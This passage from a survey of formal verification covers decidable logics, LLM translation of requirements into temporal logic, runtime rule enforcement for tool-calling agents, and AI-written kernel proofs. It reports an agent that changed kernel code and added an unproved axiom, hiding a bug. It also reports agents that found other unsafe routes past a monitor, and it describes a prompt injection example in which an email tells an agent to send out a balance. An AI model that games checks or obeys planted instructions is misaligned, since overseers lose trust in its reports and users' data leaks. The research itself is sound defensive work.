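Mutual exclusion for any number of clients falls inside EPR. Take the two-part invariant from the Ivy lock example, that no two clients hold the lock and that nobody holds it while it is free:

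∀i ∀j. h(i) ∧ h(j) → i = j

∀i. h(i) → ¬free

To check that granting the lock to client c preserves the first part, the solver looks for a violation, meaning a state in which both statements are true and the lock is free, but two different clients, a and b, hold it after the grant. The search needs three clients, a, b and c, to exist, and everything else in it is a "for all" statement. Removing other clients cannot make a "for all" statement false, so if a violation exists, one exists with at most three clients, and checking three is enough to cover any number. The solver can substitute a, b and c for the variables in every possible way, which gives nine instances of the first statement and three of the second, and treat the result as a propositional formula. It finds no violation, because a free lock has no holder, so only c can hold it after the grant.

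The statement that every client has another client ahead of it falls outside:

∀i ∃j. ahead(j, i)

If client a is substituted for i, the statement requires a new client ahead of a, then another ahead of that one, and so on. If "ahead" is an ordering, only an infinite set of clients satisfies the statement. The solver may then never stop, and a counterexample may be too large to display.

Ivy accepts somewhat more than basic EPR. Consider a graph of object types, in which an arrow runs from one type to another whenever a function maps the first to the second, or whenever "there exists" an object of the second type appears inside "for every" object of the first. The formula is decidable if the arrows form no cycle. "Every client has sent some message" adds an arrow from clients to messages, which doesn't form a cycle by itself. A function that gives each message's sender adds an arrow from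 messages to clients, which completes a cycle.

Real protocols are rarely written in this form. Paxos, a family of protocols that unreliable computers use to agree on a value, relies on numbered rounds and majority votes, neither of which EPR can describe directly. Padon and colleagues replaced the numbers with an arbitrary ordered set and treated sets of computers as objects of a separate type, described by axioms such as "any two majorities have a member in common". Since the axioms are true of the numbers and majorities in the actual protocol, whatever follows from them holds for that protocol. To break the remaining cycles, the user defines new relations that replace "there exists" formulas, and the tool checks that each replacement is sound. They call this step the most creative part of the method. With the method, they verified the safety of Paxos and several variants, three of which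 had never had a machine-checked safety proof. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) likewise notes that encoding a protocol in EPR is not always straightforward, but that the check is then fully automatic.

### Patterns, structured English and GR(1)

LTL is already decidable, so restrictions on it serve other purposes. Some make formulas easier to get right, and others make synthesis affordable.

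In 1998 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of property patterns. Each combines a kind of requirement with a scope. The kinds include absence (something never happens), response (one event always leads to another) and precedence (one event happens only after another). The scope can be the whole run, the part before or after some event, or the stretch between two events. In a follow-up survey of 555 specifications, they found that 92% matched a pattern. Suppose the server must grant nothing after an operator closes it until the operator reopens it. This is absence with the scope "after … until", and the catalogue supplies the formula:

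G((close ∧ ¬reopen) → (¬grant W reopen))

W ("weak until") works like U, except that the second event need not happen. Somebody writing the formula by hand could easily use U instead, which would require the server's operator to reopen it.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) applies a similar idea to sentences. The user writes in restricted English with slots for scope, condition, component, timing and response, as in "whenever client_1_waiting the server shall eventually satisfy client_1_holding". Each combination of slots has a fixed translation, here G(r₁ → F h₁), so the same sentence always produces the same formula. Changing "eventually" to "at the next timepoint" replaces F with X. The user still has to choose the timing the requirement calls for.

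GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a fragment of LTL for synthesis, which Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced in 2006. A GR(1) specification contains rules about initial states and single steps, together with one implication: if certain things happen infinitely often in the environment, then certain other things happen infinitely often in the system. For two clients of the lock server it could be

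(G F ¬h₁ ∧ G F ¬h₂) → (G F ¬r₁ ∧ G F ¬r₂)

A GR(1) specification can require that if neither client keeps the lock forever, then neither waits forever. Since a waiting client here stops waiting only when it gets the lock, every waiting client is eventually served under that condition. Synthesis from GR(1) takes time polynomial in the number of states, and ten propositions allow at most 1,024 states, whereas the bound for LTL in general is doubly exponential. However, GR(1) cannot express some guarantees, such as F G ¬restart, which requires the server to eventually stop restarting permanently.

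### From English to a temporal formula

Patterns and structured English require a person to do the formalizing, whereas language models can start from ordinary sentences. Given the requirement "client 2 always gets its turn in the end", a translator first identifies the phrases that describe states or events. It then grounds each phrase, which means linking it to a system variable such as h₂. Next it translates the remaining words into logical structure, and finally a program checks the result.

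Before translating a sentence, many systems hide the phrases that name particular events. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) replaced these phrases with placeholders, so that "every request leads to a grant" and "every alarm leads to a shutdown" become the same sentence. They trained a translator on 28,000 sentences in this common form, each paired with a formula.

Replacing phrases with placeholders can itself introduce errors. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, show a GPT model dropping the word "eventually" during this step. Their own system uses a smaller model that only labels each word with the number of the proposition it belongs to, or with 0, so it can't alter the sentence. A second model then writes the formula under grammar constraints. At each step, a program works out which symbols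 could legally come next, between 1 and 20 out of a vocabulary of 32,182, and gives all others zero probability. The same restriction applies during training, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid symbols that could never be correct.

After training on 2,000 examples, this system translated more than 99% of test sentences correctly on each of three datasets of robot commands and similar instructions. But the datasets contain only 39, 142 and 188 distinct formulas. When English and colleagues trained the system without one of the datasets and tested it on that one, accuracy fell to between 21% and 63%. The grammar guarantees that a formula is well formed, but the formula may still have the wrong meaning.

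*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lets users correct, piece by piece, the translation of a sentence into a formula. It shows which part of the formula comes from which part of the sentence, for example by pairing "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁). A user who sees a wrong pair edits it, and the model translates again with the correction in its prompt. To test the system, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult, and a translation counted as correct only if it had the meaning the sentence's author intended.

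In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) tried to reach similar accuracy with models small enough to run locally, so that companies need not send confidential requirements to an outside provider. Their system retrieves similar sentences with known translations, constrains the output to the grammar, and returns parsing errors to the model. The table gives results on the 36 difficult sentences. Examples "overlap" if they come from the test sentences or share their structure.

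| System and model | Correct without overlapping examples | Correct with overlapping examples | Correct after user corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| nl2spec, Codex | 44.4% | 58.3% | 86.1% |
| nl2spec, GPT-3.5 | 33.3% | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| LTLGuard, Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0% | 75.0% | not tested |

Much of the remaining error comes from ambiguous sentences. For example, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" was meant to cover every case where a and b are not both true, but LTLGuard without overlapping examples translated it to cover only cases where both are false. Counting such plausible readings as correct raises its score from 50.0% to 63.9%. A decision procedure can show that the two readings differ, but not which one the author intended.

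Tests with parts of LTLGuard switched off suggest that retrieved examples do more than the symbolic tools to help the model get the meaning right. On a separate set of 70 requirements, Qwen2.5-14B alone got the meaning right in 68.5% of cases. Putting the grammar in its prompt and constraining its output lowered this to 50.0%, and adding retrieved examples to that setup raised it to 75.7%.

LTLGuard also checks whether a set of requirements is satisfiable. Andresel and colleagues gave it three: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The translation was

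G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

and the solver reported a conflict. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model wrongly produced G ¬request. The solver again reported a conflict, this time because of the translation error. With two other wordings, one version of the system joined correct formulas with "or" instead of "and", which makes the conflict disappear. A consistency check finds only errors that produce a contradiction.

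A decidable logic also lets a program compare formulas. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses LTL over finite traces, in which every formula translates into a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Two language models, each at two settings, propose four formulas for a sentence. For each formula, a program builds one machine for the traces that only this formula accepts and another for the traces that it rejects but some other formula accepts. The program then extracts short example traces from both machines.

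One formula for "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" might allow a visit to B before A, while another forbids it. A program finds a trace with such a visit, a language model judges whether the sentence permits it, and the models that proposed the formulas receive the verdict. This repeats until the formulas agree or nearly agree. Judging one trace should be easier than writing a whole formula. In an undecidable logic, no program could always determine whether two formulas disagree.

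NeuroSTAR's measured gain on existing benchmarks was small. It scored 96.4% and 100% on two datasets from which Saha and colleagues had removed ambiguous sentences, while prompting the same models with the same number of examples scored 93.4% and 97.4%. Saha and colleagues also found serious flaws in the benchmarks. In one, 76% of the test pairs also appeared in the training data.

Virginia's driving laws were a harder test. Their sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for the sentences in a standard benchmark. The four initial formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of the benchmark inputs but only 25.0% of the legal ones. NeuroSTAR produced a final formula for 107 of 108 sections, and one of those formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human raters examined one of the shortest traces that violated the formula, and in 89 cases a majority agreed that the trace also violated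 the law. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be correct, since a formula can be right about one trace and wrong about many others.

Requirements about physical systems also involve quantities. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with comparisons between measured values and attaches time limits to the temporal operators. The requirement that an aircraft climb above 10,000 feet within half an hour, at 200 knots or more, becomes

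F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048.0 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89)

with time in seconds, altitude in metres and speed in metres per second. After 1,800 seconds, a monitor can decide from the recorded measurements whether the aircraft complied. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to interpret the sentence but leave durations, unit conversions and arithmetic to ordinary programs. Training rewarded correct intermediate steps, though less if the final formula was wrong.

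On Ye and colleagues' own benchmark, 51% of ReasonSTL's translations from English matched the reference formula, compared with 42% for a version that used neither tools nor explicit reasoning and 26% for Claude Opus 4.7. But automatic matching rejects correct formulas written in an unexpected form. When people judged 100 of the English cases by meaning, ReasonSTL and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 53%. The small model therefore did as well as a much larger one, and its apparent lead came mostly from writing formulas in the expected form.

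### Temporal rules for running agents

Checking is easier when there is only one run to consider. An AI agent acts through tool calls, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and a program can check each call before it takes effect. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system for this called Agent-C. Its rules can require that one call come before or after another, that calls occur in a certain sequence, or that all calls to a tool meet a condition. One rule for a shop's customer-service agent requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order. Slightly simplified, its translation into first-order logic is

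∀t. call(t) = get_order → ∃t′ < t. call(t′) = find_user ∧ output(t′) = owner(order(t))

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the session could satisfy all the rules. If the agent has not identified the customer, no later call can repair the violation, so Agent-C rejects the proposal and has the model generate another. Agent-C therefore checks each call for a safety violation, which is by definition one that no continuation can repair. A rule that every opened file must later be closed does not block opening a file, because a later call can close it, but the session cannot end normally while the file is open.

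Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and on their own tasks in which a user tries to make the agent break the rules. The table shows the retail results, from 115 ordinary and 17 adversarial tasks. "Completed" means the agent did what the task required and followed the policy.

| Agent | Followed policy, ordinary tasks | Completed, ordinary tasks | Followed policy, adversarial tasks | Did the intended harm |
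|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 0% |

The 100% figures follow from the design if the rules express the policy correctly. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking actions could easily have left the agents stuck. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study on τ-bench in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C helps the model find a permitted call instead of only refusing, which may account for part of the difference. Dantas and colleagues caution that most of the field's main findings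 rest on one or two studies in narrow domains.

Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds. Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the English policy. With these rules, Qwen3-8B followed the policy on every ordinary retail task and completed 42.1% of them, the same results as with handwritten rules.

Agent-C's language isn't strictly decidable, since its rules can combine quantifiers with multiplication and operations on text. Agent-C stays safe because it accepts a call only if the solver finds that a valid continuation exists. If the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C rejects the call, which limits what the agent can do but doesn't break a rule. The rules can't refer to the next step or to the results of future calls, and they govern only tool calls, not what the agent writes to the customer.

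### Coordination protocols repaired from counterexamples

Several agents working together can fail even if each follows its own rules. Two agents may each hold a lock that the other needs, or one may wait for a message from an agent that has already finished. These failures depend on timing, so a protocol may pass every test and still allow them. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 design coordination protocols from task descriptions and repair them using the model checker TLC.

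The model first lists the agents, the locks and the channels through which agents can send messages. It then writes each agent's behaviour in PlusCal, a notation that resembles a programming language and translates into TLA+. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a document or asking for changes, the code includes both branches. TLC explores every branch and every order of steps. It checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the agents never deadlock, and that no held locks or unread messages remain at the end. If a check fails, the model receives the sequence of steps that led to the failure and revises the code.

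On 48 tasks with three to seven agents, 62.5% of the protocols passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after at most four repairs. At the first attempt, 14 of 16 protocols passed for easy tasks, but only 4 of 16 passed for hard ones. In one recurring error, a coordinating agent stopped after the expected number of messages, although another agent might still have to resend one after a failed tool call. No final check took longer than a minute, even though the largest protocol had 7.7 million states.

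Xia and colleagues compared verified and unverified protocols in 270 runs of agents on 15 tasks. With verified protocols, the share of runs with deadlocks or livelocks (in a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress) fell from 31.1% to 14.1%, and average completion of the tasks' objectives rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. Failures remained partly because the agents receive the verified protocol as instructions in a prompt. A monitor rejects messages on undeclared channels but does not force the agents to take their steps in the verified order.

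TLA+ is not a decidable logic, but TraceFix gets automatic answers by fixing the number of agents, limiting message queues (to three messages per channel by default), and checking only safety properties. Xia and colleagues left out liveness because requiring every run to finish would rule out protocols in which a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a document.

### Requirements that do not fit

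Critics of restricted logics say that many important requirements fall outside them. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) points out that invariants with only "for all" quantifiers are not always enough to prove what a program needs. *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) gives an example involving timing. A failure detector decides which computers in a network have crashed, and the study verified one for unknown limits on message delay and processor speed. The specifications did not fit Ivy's decidable theories, and Ivy had no support for reasoning about clocks. Ivy could convert liveness properties into safety properties, but a user still had to guide it to the necessary invariants, so the researchers made their own conversion. Outside the decidable fragment, Ivy was no longer guaranteed to give an answer, but it still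 proved most of the researchers' invariants without further help.

Defenders can reply that a requirement often fits a decidable logic after some rewriting, as Paxos did even though it involves numbers and majorities. For the lock server, the restricted tools cover most requirements as long as the set of clients is fixed and finite, and EPR covers mutual exclusion for any number of clients. The difficult requirements combine several features, such as guaranteed service for any number of clients under policies that depend on the whole history of requests.

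Rewriting a requirement to suit the checker can also change what it requires. When TLC ran out of time, TraceFix's repairs reduced the queue limit or simplified how agents retry failed actions. Xia and colleagues found that such repairs could remove behaviour the original task was meant to include. Verification clearly helped on tasks where TLC had found deadlocks, but results were mixed where it had timed out. An AI system that can edit the model as well as the protocol may pass the check by making the problem easier. Padon and colleagues guard against this by having the tool check each rewriting step, though people must still confirm that the axioms are true of the real system.

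The value of the restriction also depends on what happens when automation fails. In Padon and colleagues' comparison, an unprovable step in Isabelle required work from an experienced user. If a language model can do that work reliably, predictable automation saves less labour, though a failed proof attempt still produces no counterexample.

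## The case for rich logics with AI-written proofs

A machine-checked proof has usually taken more human effort than writing the software it covers. That effort kept most engineers away from expressive logics, rather than doubt about the proofs. If AI systems can write the proofs, advocates see little reason to avoid these logics. A model's failed attempts do no harm, because the proof checker rejects them. Engineers also don't have to change the requirement to suit a tool, as TraceFix did when it shortened message queues so that TLC could finish.

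The argument holds only if verifiers and proof assistants can express requirements about time and secrecy, for which most have no built-in operators. AI systems must also be able to write proofs of the size that real software needs.

### Temporal logic inside a richer logic

Neither Lean nor Verus comes with "always" or "eventually", but a user can define them with an embedding like Gordon's. An execution is a function ex from natural numbers to states, and a temporal property is a predicate on executions. The notation ex↑k means the execution that remains after the first k states of ex, so (ex↑k)(n) = ex(k + n). The operators are then ordinary quantified formulas.

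| Operator | Applied to an execution | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Always | (G P)(ex) | ∀k. P(ex↑k) |
| Eventually | (F P)(ex) | ∃k. P(ex↑k) |
| Leads-to | (P ⇝ Q)(ex) | ∀k. P(ex↑k) → ∃m. Q(ex↑(k + m)) |

A statement about one state, such as h(i), is treated as a temporal property that is true of an execution when the statement is true in its first state. The formula P ⇝ Q, read "P leads to Q", abbreviates G(P → F Q), so guaranteed service for client i is written r(i) ⇝ h(i).

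With these definitions, the rules of temporal logic become theorems that the user can prove. Suppose P ⇝ Q and Q ⇝ R, and P holds at position k. Then Q holds at some position k + m, and R holds at some position k + m + m′, so P ⇝ R. The proof needs only quantifiers and addition. The theorem is higher-order because it quantifies over the predicates P, Q and R, so one proof covers every later use.

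*LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) is a library of this kind for Lean. It represents a formula by the set of traces that satisfy it, and it allows both finite and infinite traces. A formula can contain any Lean expression, including arithmetic that plain LTL can't express. For example, suppose that at every step the distance to a car either is zero or shrinks by at least 1 by the next step. The distance must then eventually fall below 100. This conclusion doesn't follow in plain LTL, which can only represent "distance < 100" as a proposition p with no connection to the numbers.

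Other researchers have extended LTL with arithmetic while keeping the reasoning as automatic as possible. Vin and Miller object that this excludes useful theories, such as real arithmetic with exponents or trigonometric functions, which is often needed to model physical systems. In a proof assistant, the user can supply a proof where automatic procedures fail.

One of their examples concerns a number n that starts at 5 and is squared at every step:

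n = 5 ∧ G(X n = n²) → G(n ≥ 5)

The four-line proof applies a library theorem for induction on time. Lean's simplifier then proves the starting case and turns the temporal operators into quantifiers over positions, which leaves the goal that 5 ≤ n implies 5 ≤ n². An existing Lean procedure for nonlinear inequalities proves this goal.

*Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar embedding in Verus, but only for infinite executions. Its definitions take 85 lines, and users have to trust that they capture temporal logic correctly. Vin and Miller avoid the need for such trust for LTL by defining LTL's usual meaning separately and proving in Lean that their translation preserves that meaning.

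The two hosts also divide the work differently. In Verus, an SMT solver does most of the reasoning about individual steps, but it has no decision procedure for temporal operators, so Sun and colleagues proved more than 70 general temporal lemmas in advance. They used the transitivity lemma over 50 times in their case studies.

### Proving that every request is granted

Guaranteed service depends on fairness, and Lamport's rule WF1 turns a fairness assumption into a leads-to property. As Sun and colleagues state it, P ⇝ Q follows from four conditions on an action A:

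1. Any step from a state where P holds ends in a state where P or Q holds.
2. Taking A in a state where P holds ends in a state where Q holds.
3. A is possible in every state where P holds.
4. A is weakly fair, so the system eventually takes it if it stays possible.

To see why the rule works, suppose that P holds at some point and Q never holds afterwards. P then holds forever by condition 1. A stays possible forever by condition 3, so the system eventually takes A by condition 4. Condition 2 then makes Q true, which contradicts the assumption that Q never holds.

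Now suppose that the lock server keeps waiting clients in a queue and has three actions. *Request* puts an idle client at the back of the queue. *Grant* is possible when the lock is free and the queue is not empty. It removes the client at the front of the queue and gives it the lock. *Release* is possible when a client holds the lock, and it frees the lock. Assume that Grant and Release are both weakly fair. For Release, this means that every client holding the lock eventually releases it.

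Let w(i, k) mean that client i is in the queue with exactly k clients ahead of it. WF1 applies once to each row of this table.

| Stage | P | A | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock becomes free | w(i, k) and the lock is held | Release | w(i, k) and the lock is free |
| Client i moves up | w(i, k) with k > 0, and the lock is free | Grant | w(i, k − 1) and the lock is held |
| Client i gets the lock | w(i, 0) and the lock is free | Grant | h(i) |

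In the first row, a new request joins behind client i, which leaves P true. Grant is impossible while a client holds the lock, and Release leads to Q. These facts establish conditions 1 and 2, and condition 3 holds because the holder can release the lock. In the second row, new requests again join behind client i, and Release is impossible because nobody holds the lock. Grant removes the client at the front, which is not client i because k > 0, so client i moves up one place. In the third row, client i is at the front, and Grant gives it the lock.

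Transitivity joins the first two rows. Whether the lock is held or free at the start, w(i, k) ⇝ w(i, k − 1) for every k > 0. The first and third rows give w(i, 0) ⇝ h(i) in the same way. Ordinary induction on k then yields w(i, k) ⇝ h(i) for every k. A waiting client always has some finite number of clients ahead of it, so

∀i. r(i) ⇝ h(i)

The argument does not depend on the total number of clients, so the result holds for any number of them. The position k is the rank. WF1 handles only one stage at a time, so the induction over k is done in the surrounding logic. Conditions 1 to 3 concern single steps and contain no temporal operators, so an SMT solver can often check them unaided, but the person or model writing the proof has to find the stages.

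### Liveness of cluster controllers

Sun and colleagues used this method to verify controllers that they wrote for Kubernetes, a system that manages applications on clusters of machines. A controller is a program that compares the cluster with a description of its desired state and corrects any differences. One unverified controller for ZooKeeper, a coordination service, creates a network service, then a configuration, then the servers. If it crashes after the first step and restarts, it finds the network service and skips the configuration as if that existed too, so the cluster never reaches the desired state.

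The requirement that rules this out is short. With desire(d) for "d is the current description" and match(d) for "the cluster matches d", it is

∀d. G desire(d) ⇝ G match(d)

If the description eventually stops changing, the cluster must come to match it and continue to match it. No controller could guarantee this if it crashed at every step, so Sun and colleagues assume that any number of crashes and failed requests can occur but that they eventually stop. The proof first shows that the controller's environment stabilizes, and then that the controller makes the cluster match the description from whatever state the earlier failures left behind.

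They verified controllers for three applications. The liveness proof for the ZooKeeper controller took about two person-months, including working out the strategy, and the other two took about two person-weeks. Verus checks each controller in under three minutes. While proving the ZooKeeper controller correct, they found a bug in how it recovered from a crash during scaling, and then found a similar bug in the widely used controller they had taken as a reference. Earlier researchers had tested that controller extensively by injecting faults but missed the bug, which appears only with particular timing and workloads.

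People wrote Anvil's proofs, which have 4.5 to 7.4 lines for each line of code. Anvil therefore supports the claim about expressiveness and shows how much proof-writing AI would have to take over. About 40% of the proof text establishes invariants, and most of the rest applies temporal rules.

### A no-leak theorem for every agent program

Checking secrecy requires comparing several runs, and AI agents make secrecy important in practice. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker might plant an instruction in a customer's email telling the agent that reads it to send out the account balance. One defence labels data by origin, for instance as secret or untrusted, and blocks actions that would send labelled data to the wrong place.

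Such tracking is easy to get wrong. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak in CaMeL, an earlier system of this kind. The program below illustrates the leak. Two public variables, *rich* and *tmp*, start out true.

1. If the balance is above a threshold, set *tmp* to false.
2. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is true, send an email.

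When the balance is high, *tmp* becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the assignment in step 2, so *rich* stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. No email goes out when the balance is low, so the attacker learns whether the balance is high. A monitor that watches only one run misses this leak because it cannot label an assignment that did not happen.

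Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which a program can prompt a language model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value carries a label, and every rule of execution passes labels on. They proved in Lean that programs in this language satisfy noninterference, which means that data an observer may not see does not affect what the observer sees. Because models sample their answers at random, the theorem is about probabilities. Like most guarantees of this type, it permits leaks only through whether a program finishes.

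The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model has not yet generated, while a HyperLTL model checker checks one finite system at a time. Real policies need exceptions, so a programmer can explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem guarantees that such an exception does not weaken the protection of secrets.

The Lean development also contains the interpreter that runs the agents and calls the model, so the theorems apply to the program that executes. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks off, and turning them on halved CaMeL's score. Noninterference alone can't guarantee a perfect result on such a test, because it enforces the labels and exceptions people chose, which may permit something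 harmful.

### An operating system kernel verified by AI agents

The strongest evidence that AI can do this work comes from xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe a Rocq proof about its kernel, which AI agents running Claude Code wrote under their direction. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several processor cores at once, and includes a file system that must survive power failures. The kernel's developers hadn't designed it for verification.

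The proof uses concurrent separation logic, whose basic statement has the form a ↦ v. It means that memory address a contains v and that the part of the program being verified is the only one that owns a. Since nobody else can touch an address that this part owns, a proof about one function can ignore everything happening elsewhere. The symbol ∗ joins statements about separate resources. Memory that several cores share belongs to an invariant, which must hold at every instant. For a lock stored at address l, a simplified version is

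lock(l, P) = (l ↦ 0 ∗ P) ∨ (l ↦ 1)

When the lock is free, l contains 0 and the invariant also holds P, a predicate describing whatever the lock protects. For a shared counter, P could be "the address *count* contains some number". A core that acquires the lock receives P, which gives it sole ownership of the counter. It must give P back to release the lock. The specification works for every predicate P, including predicates that describe other locks, so it belongs to higher-order logic.

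Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended this logic from memory to the rest of the machine. Their model covers registers, page tables, interrupts, the disk controller and power failures, and it builds on the official formal description of RISC-V processors. Steps of different cores can interleave in the middle of an instruction. A function's specification is that the processor can safely run forever from the start of the function, provided that it can safely run forever from the point where the function returns. The specification can't simply describe the state at the end, because a processor never finishes.

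The top-level theorem describes which sequences of characters can appear on the console, without referring to any of this machinery. If the user types *echo hello world*, the system may print only *hello world* or one of a specified set of errors, such as an out-of-memory error. The theorem also covers pipelines of commands and files that persist after a restart. If the user overwrites the shell's own program file, the theorem no longer guarantees the output, but the kernel's internal invariants still hold.

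This is a safety property, and a machine that never prints anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled that out by running the system and watching it print. They have not yet proved liveness (that processes keep making progress) or secrecy (that one process can't leak data to another). So although their logic is rich, the theorem doesn't show that agents can prove those properties at the same scale.

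| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rocq code | 1,597,440 lines, of which tools generated 331,166 and agents wrote the rest |
| Elapsed time | 102 days, including the design of the logic |
| Recorded human prompts | 6,058, with a median length of 13 words |
| Recorded running time of the agents | 2,153 hours |
| Claude subscriptions | Less than $3,000 |
| Time to check everything | 81 minutes on 24 virtual processors |

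The figures for prompts and running time are slightly low because about 9% of the session records are missing. The cost excludes rented computers and, more importantly, the time of two experts in operating systems and verification. Their prompts came to about 160,000 words, three times the length of their paper.

The agents wrote about 725,000 lines specifically about the kernel, or 109 for each line of its source. The number is so high partly because the proof covers the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Any change to the source moves addresses throughout the program and breaks proofs that mention them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would want to repair the proofs after every recompilation. The agents repaired them for 26 new versions of the kernel. For the 25 versions with surviving records, the median was 35 minutes and two prompts per version.

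The proof effort exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in a user program, and two in the RISC-V model and its tools. In one kernel bug, a process deleting a file marked its storage as available slightly too early. If a second process reused and then deleted that storage at the wrong moment, the storage stayed lost until the next restart.

After finishing their development in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate all of it into Lean. The translation took some supervision, though far less than the original work. The Lean version was half as long and checked about five times faster. One of the two researchers switched the shared repository to Lean, and the other barely noticed a difference apart from the speed. If that experience is typical, the choice between two proof assistants of similar strength matters less once agents write the proofs.

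### What the agents did badly

The agents were good at proving functions that already had clear specifications, but poor at inventing the concepts needed to write those specifications. For the file system, they first described what every function did to the bytes on the disk. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. They succeeded after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files, directories and directory trees, and write the specifications in those terms. People also had to decide which parts of the kernel owned which shared data.

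When a task was unclear, an agent could keep adding lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. For one file-system function, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved axiom, which hid a bug it had not noticed. Starting over with a more precise goal usually helped, though three parts of the project needed three attempts each. On two especially hard proofs, progress came from having other agents review the design before anyone tried to complete the proof.

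AI has been most successful in mathematics under similar conditions, where the statement to prove is already precise. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that Lean certified the proof and that human experts have understood it. Such results are strong evidence that AI can find proofs that had eluded experts, but little evidence about whether it can work out what a lock server or a file system should guarantee, because mathematicians had already formulated the conjecture.

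### Proofs too long to read

Defenders of AI-written proofs say that readers need to understand only the theorem and the definitions it uses. This is their answer to critics who may ask what a proof is worth if no person understands it, since nobody will ever read 1.6 million lines of Rocq. In the xv6 project, readers can skip the specifications for individual functions, which take up about 85,000 lines, because they are steps in the proof and do not appear in the final theorem. If two of these specifications conflict, Rocq rejects the proof that combines them.

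Kaashoek and Zeldovich had Rocq list every definition that the meaning of the console theorem depends on. Excluding the RISC-V processor model and the stored program files, these definitions total 4,627 lines.

| Part of the statement | Lines |
|---|---|
| What the console may show | 1,591 |
| Devices | 1,797 |
| Shared memory and the machine as a whole | 1,202 |
| Initial disk contents | 37 |

The statement is 0.3% of the development, which largely answers the objection about the proof's length. But it is 70% as long as the kernel's source, so reading it carefully is a substantial job. The processor model adds about 21,000 lines, though it comes from the organisation that maintains RISC-V and is used by other projects. Users must also trust Rocq's proof checker, the translation of the processor model into Rocq, and a script that converts the compiled kernel into Rocq data.

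A proof can be correct even if these parts contain errors. To look for such errors, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a simulated processor design and a physical RISC-V board, and compared the results with their model. They found 35 discrepancies. In the most serious disk discrepancy, their model carried out requests in the order they arrived, but the emulated disk could reorder them. The disk driver proof had assumed a disk that behaved differently from the emulated one, so they had to revise both the model and the proof.

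They also nearly missed an error in a theorem. Near the end of the project, they asked an agent to confirm that all tasks were complete. It replied that crash safety was unfinished, because the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about files surviving a crash, even though Rocq had accepted its proof. An agent had recorded the problem earlier, in one bullet point of a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

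## The case for reducing rich properties to simpler ones

The xv6 proof took even AI agents a long time, and supporters of the third view would rely less on proof. They agree that an AI system should state a requirement for people to read in whatever logic expresses it most clearly. A program should then transform the requirement into simpler ones, or split the work into parts, so that automatic tools can do most of the checking.

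Reducing rich properties to simpler ones would keep specifications expressive without giving up counterexamples. A faulty transformation would undermine every result that depends on it, but its developers need to prove it correct only once, and sometimes a proof assistant can check each result instead. The larger difficulty is that every transformation has drawbacks. Some handle only certain properties, others only small systems, and many report errors in terms the user never wrote.

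### Two runs in one program

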